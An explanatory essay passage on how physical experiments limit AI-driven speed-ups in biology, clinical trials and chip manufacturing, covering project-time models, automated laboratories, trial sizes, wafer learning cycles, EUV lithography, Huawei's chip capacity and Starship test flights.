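Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed that very advanced AI might speed up cognitive tasks 100-fold and physical tasks 25-fold, values they chose from the upper part of the range. For current AI, they assumed a twofold speed-up for both. They call the high values conservative because some published figures are higher. But those figures describe single tasks in favourable conditions, often compared with one person working by hand, and successes are more likely to be published. The researchers also point out that robots mainly raise throughput, as in the search for a hydrogen catalyst.

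They then applied the time formula to an invented three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, including three months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. The table shows the project's length in months.

| | Physical work at normal speed | Physical work 2× faster | Physical work 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at normal speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
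| Cognitive work 2× faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the last cell, the cognitive work takes 0.24 months and the compressible physical work takes 0.36 months. Adding the three months of biological waiting brings the project to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The waiting grows from 8% of the project to 83%. If the cognitive work were sped up 1,000 times instead of 100, the project would finish less than a week earlier.

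The result depends heavily on the assumption that three months are irreducible. If nine of the 12 physical months were irreducible, as they might be in a study of ageing mice, the project would take 9.4 months, less than a fourfold speed-up. With only one irreducible month, it would take 1.7 months, a 21-fold speed-up.

The model also counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive work that AI could do 100 times faster. Ethics approval took an average of 50 to 138 days in the studies Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. If AI filled in the forms instantly but the committee still took 50 days, the project would last more than five months.

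Eight senior biomedical researchers judged the speed-up estimates for Hebenstreit and colleagues. Each had led a project published in a leading journal. The projects took six years on average, 73% of it spent on cognitive work. All seven who gave a view on designing experiments thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses. Seven of the eight also thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. They found large speed-ups easier to believe for paperwork such as ethics approval, where four of seven considered 100-fold plausible.

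One of the eight said that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. Another had to measure an effect three months after treatment. All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

Eight people are a very small sample, and they answered when AI was much weaker than it is now. They know laboratory work better than they know AI, so their doubts about carrying out experiments deserve more weight than their doubts about hypotheses. Even with much lower speed-ups from AI, such as 10 times for cognitive work and three times for physical work, the 36 months would shrink to 8.4, more than a fourfold gain.

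### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had already estimated a factor of ten by different reasoning in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that a future AI that surpasses leading scientists could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10.

One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often several each. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. The engineer Glenn Lockwood, in published notes on the essay, calls this argument powerfully compelling. But successful researchers also attract the most money and the best students, so some of their later discoveries may come from running more experiments rather than from thinking better.

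Amodei also uses the history of CRISPR as an example. Biologists first noticed its odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2007 experiments showed that the repeats belong to a defence against viruses, and in 2012 researchers turned the system into a tool for cutting chosen DNA. The decisive experiments took weeks or months, so very little of the 25-year wait was unavoidable. But better reasoning alone could not have removed all the rest. Biologists found the clue to the system's purpose by matching the DNA between the repeats to the DNA of known viruses, and in 1987 they had hardly any virus genomes for comparison.

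Amodei allows for delays from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials, according to Shimabukuro (2026), whose summary of the essay was written with help from ChatGPT. He doesn't claim that reasoning can replace these slow parts. Lockwood quotes a passage in which Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, though both would be a speed-up of at least 100-fold. His greater scepticism about the second makes sense if the main limit is the wait for the first results, since many projects can run in parallel but none can finish within a few months.

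Amodei's factor of ten and that of Hebenstreit and colleagues agree partly by coincidence, because Amodei estimates how many discoveries a whole field makes per year, while Hebenstreit and colleagues model how long one project takes.

Most of the speedup since 2024 has been in the work before and after experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which use its agents for analysis, annotation and coordination (Fortune, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026).

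In August, Anthropic's models designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, and succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). This design work used to take protein engineers months per target. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that this step still takes weeks. A drug based on such a protein would then need years of further tests.

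Few laboratories have noticed much change at the bench. R&D World reports a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science research non-profit, in which 54% of respondents saw benefits from AI in regulatory submissions and reporting but only 1% saw value in the wet lab. The survey doesn't directly test Amodei's estimate, which was about what more capable AI could achieve over 5 to 10 years. He still placed the acceleration in the years ahead in September 2026, in remarks to the United Nations quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

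### Automated biology in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, reported that they had used GPT-5 to cut the cost of cell-free protein production by 40%, from an earlier record of $698 a gram to $422. The model wrote recipes for plates with 384 tiny wells, and software rejected any plate that the laboratory's robots could not prepare. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each well contained. GPT-5 then used the results to write the next recipes. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

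The six rounds took six months, but six reactions of 20 hours add up to five days. Even if each round needed several batches, the reactions took a small part of the six months. Smith and colleagues also had to dilute chemicals that the robots dispensed badly, buy ingredients GPT-5 suggested and improve the bacterial extract. The last three rounds took about three weeks each, which suggests a better-prepared laboratory could run many more rounds a year without changing the biology.

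The saving did not come from GPT-5 alone. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, better data and the paper describing the earlier record. The team also began using the improved extract and a new DNA template in that round. It took the $698 figure from that paper rather than measuring it again in its own laboratory. Still, Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier record, called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

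The project also shows that a fast parallel test can mislead. The cheapest recipe made about 3 grams of protein per litre in ordinary tubes but only 0.3 grams in the small wells, the lowest well yield of the six best recipes in the final comparison. This was probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the wells. The result also may not hold for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six were made in amounts visible with a standard laboratory method.

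At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI does more of the planning. A user types a request, and a group of AI agents designs and runs the DNA experiment on more than 20 types of equipment. People only restock chemicals and service the machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), which summarises the researchers' November 2026 paper in *Nature*. In its longest demonstration, the system wrote digital data into DNA, stored it and read it back without errors.

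An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes how the agents improved a method for building DNA with an enzyme that adds one base at a time. One agent searched the literature for suitable washing liquids, another suggested why the yield was low, and a third wrote the code for the machines. Within five rounds of changes, the share of strands that gained the right base at each step rose from 93% to about 98%, which matches the best published results by people. That is good enough for short strands, but only about 13% of strands 100 bases long would be complete.

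AutoDNA cut the time for this search from almost 24 hours to less than seven by running similar procedures side by side. It did not speed up the reactions. Bases must also be added one after another, so a long strand takes many steps no matter how many machines are free.

Neither project had to keep cells growing during its tests, which made both easier to automate than most biology. Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that about a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house, another third suit outside contractors, and the rest are one-off tests that may never repay the cost of setting up a robot.

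### Choosing the next experiment

When each test takes weeks, a better choice of test can save more time than a faster robot. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) measured how well AI agents choose. They took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave each agent the data available at the time and asked it to commit to a next step. They graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

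The best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Many of the criteria concern interpreting earlier results, which the agents did fairly well. On the criteria for designing an experiment, the best agent scored 9%. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound that kills cells set off a strong signal inside them within 15 minutes. Nobody knew whether the signal helped kill the cells or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed a test that would settle this, but they ranked it second. If a test takes three weeks and the laboratory can run only one at a time, that ranking wastes three weeks. A laboratory that can run both tests at once loses no time, so extra capacity can partly make up for poor judgement.

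The weakness may be easy to fix. For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, the researchers added one sentence to each task drawing attention to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had. Astra then made the right decision in all five, so it evidently had the necessary biological knowledge but had not applied it.

The scores are rough because each agent tried each task only once, and the criteria treat the laboratory's decision as correct even though another experiment might have worked as well. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so it benefits if the test looks hard and important.

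### A discovery in 21 hours, and the work after it

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that began without laboratory work. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, they searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes and picked out the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd enzyme in viruses that attack bacteria. CRISPR has a similar layout, so the system might be useful for gene editing.

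Anthropic says that such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that in early October nobody yet knew what the system does. The finding's originality is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says that his unpublished research, which he had shared with Claude, describes the same system. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

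To find the function, a biologist has to return to experiments on living things. The biologist could put the genes into bacteria, infect the bacteria with other viruses and see whether the genes help them survive. Bacteria grow so fast that the test would take only days. But if it showed nothing, the biologist would need another guess about what the system does, and nobody can say in advance how many guesses it will take. More agents could propose more guesses, and a well-equipped laboratory could test many in parallel. Making a working gene-editing tool would require further rounds of experiments, first in bacteria and then in human cells, which grow much more slowly.

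### What clinical trials still have to wait for

Finding a candidate drug faster does not shorten its trials. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI-driven project on pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, that produced a candidate drug in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. The company, Insilico Medicine, had its candidate in early 2021, but the first evidence on whether it helped patients came in late 2024, from a trial in which 71 people took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Animal safety tests, a trial in healthy volunteers, permits and recruitment took most of the time in between.

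A trial that follows every patient for a fixed period lasts as long as it takes to enrol the last patient, plus that period. Suppose 20% of patients with a disease die within a year, and one drug cuts this to 18% while another cuts it to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 12,000 patients to show the first drug's benefit and about 400 to show the second's.

| | Deaths fall from 20% to 18% | Deaths fall from 20% to 10% |
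|---|---|---|
| Patients needed | About 12,000 | About 400 |
| Trial length if 100 patients join a month | 11 years | 16 months |
| Trial length if 1,000 patients join a month | 2 years | Just over 12 months |

Faster recruitment saves nine years for the weak drug but less than four months for the strong one. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable patients, although a rare disease may not have 12,000 of them. A better drug saves even more time than faster recruitment. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. But following every patient for a year still takes at least a year. The organisers could stop early if the strong drug's benefit became obvious after, say, eight months, but they would know less about its later effects.

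Better candidates would also mean fewer failed trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, developers would need about three attempts per approved drug instead of ten. That would save a great deal of money, but it would save time mainly where developers try one drug after another. If ten companies test ten drugs at once, they get their first success about as soon at either success rate.

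Surrogate measures can shorten the follow-up. A surrogate is an early sign used in place of the result that matters. For example, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood falls within weeks of effective treatment and predicts long-term health well, so developers of HIV drugs do not have to wait for patients to fall ill or die.

Other surrogates have failed. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. A surrogate is a quick test, and researchers can learn how well it predicts the real outcome only by following some patients until that outcome occurs. AI can look for promising surrogates in old records, but those surrogates may not predict the outcome for a drug that works in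 a new way.

The 2020 trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine shows how far money and urgency can shorten an experiment. It enrolled about 43,000 volunteers and had its main result in under four months, after 170 of them had caught the disease. Because the trial needed a set number of infections, enrolling more volunteers brought the result forward. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers could have been faster still, at some risk to them. However, the American regulator also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their second dose, which came three weeks after the first, and extra volunteers could not have shortened those 12 weeks.

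Large trials are good at finding rare side effects that appear quickly. If none of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, it very probably affects fewer than one person in 1,000. But even a trial of a million volunteers could not show within a year that a drug causes cancer after ten years, or that a vaccine stops working after five. Regulators usually approve a drug before they have this long-term evidence and keep monitoring the people who take it, so patients can benefit in the meantime. Testing whether a drug meant to slow ageing helps healthy 50-year-olds live longer might take 20 or 30 years.

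## Why is hardware, and chip manufacturing above all, so slow to improve?

An engineer who changes one step in making an advanced chip may wait three months to find out whether the chip still works. The wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many chips, has to go through all the other steps first. Better chips also need better machines, which can take decades to develop.

Hardware improves through four activities with very different loop times. The durations below are rough.

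| Activity | Typical wait | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | Minutes to weeks in simulation, three to five months for a first sample | Computing, then manufacturing |
| Developing a manufacturing process | Days for a partial test, two to four months for a full one | Moving test wafers through the factory |
| Building factories and tools | Three to four years for a factory, decades for a new kind of tool | Construction, suppliers and fixing faults |
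| Producing in volume | Two to four months from blank wafer to finished chip | Queues and processing |

### Designing a chip

Chip designers work much like programmers. They describe the circuit in code, and software simulates it, places billions of transistors and draws the wires between them. The simulation is very accurate because digital circuits follow exact rules, but it is slow. At 1,000 clock cycles a second, it takes more than 11 days to run the billion cycles that a real chip completes in about a second. Special machines that imitate the chip can run them in about 17 minutes.

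The design then goes to a factory, which needs a photomask (a plate that carries the pattern) for each layer of the chip. Masks for the 7 nm generation took about nine and a half days each to make, according to a survey quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, though mask makers can work on several at once. If the first samples have a fault, the designers have to order new masks and wait for another batch. The wait is shorter if the fault is only in the wiring, because the factory can finish wafers that it set aside before adding the wiring layers.

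AI already helps with chip design. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, the agent that sped up a routine for training Gemini, had also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a coming version of Google's own AI chips. Such work suits AI because software can prove that the old and new circuits always give the same output, much as Lean checks a proof. If a chip takes 18 months to design and four months to make as a sample, using AI to do the design work ten times faster would cut the total from 22 months to about six. A 100-fold speed-up would save less than two months more, because making the sample would still take four months.

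### One wafer's trip through the factory

Process development is a different job, in which engineers change how the factory makes every chip. Suppose they want narrower holes for the metal contacts between transistors and wires. One machine deposits a film of silicon dioxide on the wafer, and a second coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist, and a liquid washes away the parts the light has changed. An etching machine uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut holes in the film wherever the photoresist is gone.

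Other machines remove the remaining photoresist, clean the wafer, fill the holes with metal and polish the surface flat. Along the way, an electron microscope measures the holes. The wafer then returns to a scanner for the next layer. A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki says that exposure and etching often take only minutes, but ovens, polishing and the slowest kinds of deposition take much longer.

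An advanced chipmaking process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more, and engineers usually measure its speed in days per mask layer. An article in Semiconductor Engineering reports an average of 1 to 1.5 days, with 0.8 at the best factories. The article, which predates the newest scanners, forecast 100 layers for the 5 nm generation. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, puts the number at 70 to 75 for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, because the new scanners print more than ten of the layers and each of those replaced at least four older ones.

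A learning cycle is one pass of test wafers from a process change to measured results. The table shows how many cycles fit into a year if the process has 75 layers and engineers need two weeks to analyse the results and prepare the next change.

| Days per layer | Days in the factory | Full learning cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 113 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 75 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 4.9 |
| 0.33 (hardly any waiting) | 25 | 9.4 |

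TSMC started volume production of its 3 nm generation at the end of 2022 and of its 2 nm generation in the last quarter of 2025. At one day per layer, about 12 full learning cycles fit into those three years. Development of the two generations overlapped, so the real number for 2 nm was higher, but still far smaller than the number of rounds an AI system can complete in a day with Lean.

Engineers make up for the small number of rounds by testing many changes in each. Wafers usually move through the factory in lots of 25, and different wafers in a lot can get different treatment. A factory can also start a new test lot every week, so results arrive weekly. But if one change depends on the result of another, the engineers still have to wait for the first wafers to go through the whole process.

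The last row of the table is possible in principle because wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting, as EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, explains. On SemiWiki, a contributor estimates that a layer needs 6 to 18 hours of actual processing. In the simplest model of a queue, the total time at a machine is

processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. A machine that is busy half the time doubles the processing time, and one that is busy 90% of the time multiplies it tenfold. Real factories do better than this because they schedule their wafers, but the same trade-off applies. Michael Lercel of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, told Semiconductor Engineering that a nearly empty factory can run at raw processing speed.

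Chip factories keep their machines busy because idle ones are expensive, so part of the time wafers spend waiting is an economic choice. Factories can already move a few urgent batches to the front of every queue. A government in a hurry could keep a whole factory half empty to speed up tests, but that would at most double the number of learning cycles.

### What short tests miss

Engineers can test some ideas without running the full process. To try a new etching recipe, they can deposit one film on a blank wafer, print one pattern, etch it, cut the wafer open and look at the holes under a microscope. This kind of test, called a short loop, takes days, so engineers can run dozens in the time one learning cycle takes.

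A short loop reproduces the full process less accurately because it leaves out the steps before and after. A film may look perfect when it is new, then release trapped moisture when a later step heats it, and the moisture corrodes the metal above. Each film also pulls slightly on the wafer. After 40 layers, the wafer may have bent so much that the next pattern misses the one below by a few nanometres, even though no single film was faulty. A process with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps, and no factory can test them all. Engineers know that the steps in most pairs don't affect each other, but they can easily overlook a pair that does interact.

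The steps in chip manufacturing are hard to perfect one at a time. With photoresist, for example, the chemistry limits which settings the coating and exposure machines can use, and the uneven surface left by earlier steps limits which chemistry will work. The 2026 review *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* therefore recommends developing the material and the process together, with feedback in both directions.

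Short loops also miss rare faults. Suppose one contact in a billion fails. A microscope image of 10,000 contacts will almost certainly show nothing wrong, but a chip with ten billion contacts will have about ten bad ones. Engineers usually find such faults only by electrically testing large numbers of contacts or finished chips.

### Can AI reduce the number of tests?

Engineers developing a recipe typically try only about 100 of potentially trillions of combinations of pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, because a real test costs more than $1,000. An early experiment tested whether software can find a good recipe with fewer wafers. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, turned the task into a game in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023).

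The players had to find a recipe, or group of settings, for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A simulator calibrated on existing data replaced real wafers. Each recipe cost a player $1,000, and each batch added another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior engineers to make the same progress. Kanarik and colleagues then let three computer programs play 100 times each. The programs chose recipes much as a self-driving laboratory does, but they started with no information about plasma. Only 13 of the 300 attempts reached the target for less than the best engineer spent. One attempt that the researchers allowed to continue past $105,000 cost $739,000.

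The programs wasted most of their tests in hopeless regions, but they were good at the final adjustments, where the engineers struggled to meet all the requirements at once. So in the next version of the game, the best engineer began the search and a program finished it. The median cost fell to $52,000 with the best program and the best-timed handover. Handing over too early left the program with too little to work with, and if the handover came too late, the engineer had already spent much of the money on slow fine-tuning.

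Halving the cost would not necessarily halve the time, because the engineers tested four recipes per batch on average, while the programs tested one. At the game's prices, $20,000 buys four batches of four recipes or ten batches of one. If a batch takes a day, an engineer would spend that money in four days and a program in ten. The game also covered only one etching step, so it could not test for faults that arise when steps interact.

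Newer work has made individual steps easier to predict. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper, presents a neural network that predicts the shape an etch will leave. It cites an earlier network that predicted how far the etched pattern would deviate from the intended size, with an average error below 15%. Such predictions can rule out bad recipes, but engineers still need real wafers when they are close to the target, because small interactions between the settings matter most there.

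In another 2026 paper, *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, a self-driving system searched for the best way to deposit gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The researchers drew a simple rule from its results, which was to find the best temperature first and then adjust the power and the two gas flows one at a time. A person who followed the rule nearly matched the machine's best film after 58 runs. Rules learned from a self-driving system can therefore help people who do not have one, at least for a single film with four settings.

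Today's language models have been trained on much of the physics that the programs in the 2023 game lacked. They may be able to do the first part of the search themselves, since Kanarik and colleagues expected that built-in knowledge would allow an earlier handover. As a rough estimate, if better reasoning cut 12 full learning cycles to four, and the factory ran them with hardly any waiting, three years of process development would take about five months, a sevenfold speed-up. This assumes that all the necessary machines already exist.

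### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The scanner is the machine that took longest to develop. The shorter the wavelength of its light, the finer the pattern it can print. Older scanners use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, which turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

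Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, an account published by ASML, gives the main dates.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita presents the first EUV images in Japan |
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | ASML ships prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York |
| 2010 | A pre-production scanner reaches Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships the first production scanner |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones that contain chips made with EUV |

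Some of these 33 years could have been saved. Kinoshita's first audience did not believe him, and American researchers met the same reaction two years later. ASML gave the prototype only a small team and modest resources in 2001. More convincing calculations might have brought in money sooner. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the project also depended on governments, universities and companies in several countries, and on investors willing to wait.

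The nine years after 2010 would have been harder to shorten by thinking. The scanner worked, but it was too slow. To process 125 wafers an hour, it needed a 250-watt light source, and the engineers had underestimated how hard it would be to reach that power. With a weaker source, every exposure takes longer, so a factory needs more of these very expensive machines. Chipmakers meanwhile had to adapt their masks, photoresists and design software. A change to one often required a change to the others, so much of the work had to be done in sequence. Kinoshita had also stressed, in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2005), that every component had to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

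Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, once predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted he was 13 years out. He was an expert with a working concept, so his error suggests how little anyone can know about such a machine before building it.

ASML took 13 years to get from prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to phones containing chips made with them. A second developer would probably need less time, because it would know which approach works. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built its own prototype. In an analysis of the Chinese chip industry, Epoch AI expects that China will probably not produce EUV machines until after 2030.

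### Better chips or more chips

Even when a manufacturing process is proven, building a factory for it takes years. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached high-volume production there in the last quarter of 2024. The building for its second Arizona factory was complete by January 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but the company still had to install the machines and expected high-volume production in the second half of 2027. It had already brought that date forward because demand was strong. Customers now have to discuss their plans with TSMC at least two to three years ahead.

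More money mainly lets chipmakers build more factories at once. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion the year before. It has doubled how fast it adds advanced capacity, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts the new pace at nine factory phases built or converted a year, up from an average of four. Chipmaking machines can also run short. In 2022, ASML wanted to raise its output of EUV scanners from 40 to about 60 a year, but was held back mainly because its suppliers could not expand fast enough.

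Once a factory is running, its monthly output doesn't depend on how long each wafer takes. A factory that starts 4,000 lots a month and takes three months to process each one has 12,000 lots in progress and finishes 4,000 a month. The three months still matter for the first chips of a new design and for every learning cycle.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI could give itself more computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies like TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips. The table compares both with the software loop. "Acceleration" means that progress keeps getting faster after AI takes over the work, if regulation and other human obstacles do not interfere.

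| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to change the factories, many months to make the chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

The estimates of how far each loop could go come from a self-described rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The estimate for chip technology starts from Landauer's limit, a law of physics under which a joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The note assumes that one calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Current chips manage about 10¹³ per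 joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. But the note also cites an estimate that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, so the rest would require new kinds of devices.

Davidson and colleagues assume that energy is the limit on chip production. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise perhaps 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow about 300,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow another billion-fold increase.

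How soon each loop could reach these limits is a separate question. A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling took two years, the present kind of chip would reach its limit in about 15 years. To get there sooner, AI would have to reduce the number or length of learning cycles.

The 65% for chip technology may be too high for this reason. Forethought bases it on the historical record, in which each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, but those inputs included test wafers and machines as well as researchers. Forethought allows for this and still expects more than one doubling from twice as much thinking. If test wafers are as hard to replace with thinking as experimental compute may be, the gains could stop well short of that. Forethought itself notes that hardware experiments have to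 take place in the physical world.

Delays also differ within the chip technology loop. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but an improved ASML scanner must first be built and installed. An AI developer in a hurry would therefore start with chip designs that existing factories can make. Forethought expects that better AI would then shorten the longer delays, for instance by building factories faster.

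### Cheap power and too few chips

Know-how and factory output can limit computing power where energy is plentiful, as Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows. Electricity there costs data centres about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, and more than 85% of it comes from green sources such as wind and solar, a local official says in ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). The average temperature of 6.7 °C makes cooling cheap.

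Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, began clearing land for its Horinger data centre in October 2023 and had the first building running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. Its computers use 170 megawatts, and the site cost $6.4 billion. It has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to the November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

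Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data centre would have 40% of the computing capacity of an Nvidia one with the same power. At that ratio, Horinger's 7% corresponds to about a sixth of Colossus 2's power. The gap therefore comes from both less efficient chips and a smaller site. Huawei could get the power for a much larger site but lacks the chips to fill it.

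The same two weaknesses appear in Huawei's total output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much.

Memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Chinese factories make very little of it, and Huawei relies on old stocks of foreign memory for part of its 2026 production. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

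Epoch AI expects that by then memory will be less scarce and the processors themselves will be the main limit. Export controls prevent SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, from buying EUV scanners. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC can print finer patterns with older scanners by exposing each layer several times, but this adds steps, cost and risk. By the arithmetic above, the extra steps also make every learning cycle longer.

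SMIC also loses more chips to faults. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, its 7 nm processes have poor yields, which means that many chips on each wafer do not work. If faults fall at random, the share of good chips is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. The table uses two invented values of D and the areas of the processors in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 chips.

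| Faults per cm² | Good processors at 665 mm² (2025) | Good processors at 400 mm² (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 82% |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller processors for this reason. At the larger size, the cleaner process would nearly triple the number of good processors per wafer without any new machines. To make the process that clean, engineers have to find and remove the causes of faults over many learning cycles. Huawei is now preparing its own factories, and SemiAnalysis expects this to help it try out and improve processes.

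Horinger is only partly an example of a physical bottleneck, because the export controls are political. If China could buy EUV scanners, the gap would be smaller. But a country that cannot buy the know-how has to repeat much of the work behind it, and cheap electricity does not speed up that work. A shortage of good chips is also only part of the problem in China. ABC Color cites an estimate by the technology company Tencent that Chinese data centres use less than 30% of the capacity of their graphics processors, the kind of chip that does most AI work. Some of the existing chips are evidently in the wrong place or hard to use.

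### Rockets that can fail quickly

Other kinds of hardware allow much faster tests. SpaceX developed the upper stage of its Starship rocket using steel prototypes cheap enough to lose. Between December 2020 and May 2021, five flew to about 10 kilometres or more and tried to land upright. The first two hit the ground too fast and exploded. The third landed but blew up minutes later, the fourth broke apart in the air, and the fifth landed intact.

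The flights were about five weeks apart on average, though each lasted less than seven minutes. SpaceX kept this pace by building several prototypes at once, so the next was often nearly ready when the last one crashed. Sensors recorded pressures and temperatures throughout each flight, which gave engineers the first clues to a failure within hours. Engineers could also test an engine on the ground before a flight. They once replaced two of a prototype's three engines within about a week, whereas a chip engineer cannot replace a faulty layer in a finished wafer.

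Testing slowed as the rocket became larger and more complete. The whole Starship, with its booster, first flew in April 2023 and badly damaged its launch pad. The second flight came seven months later, after SpaceX had repaired the pad and the American aviation regulator had approved another attempt.

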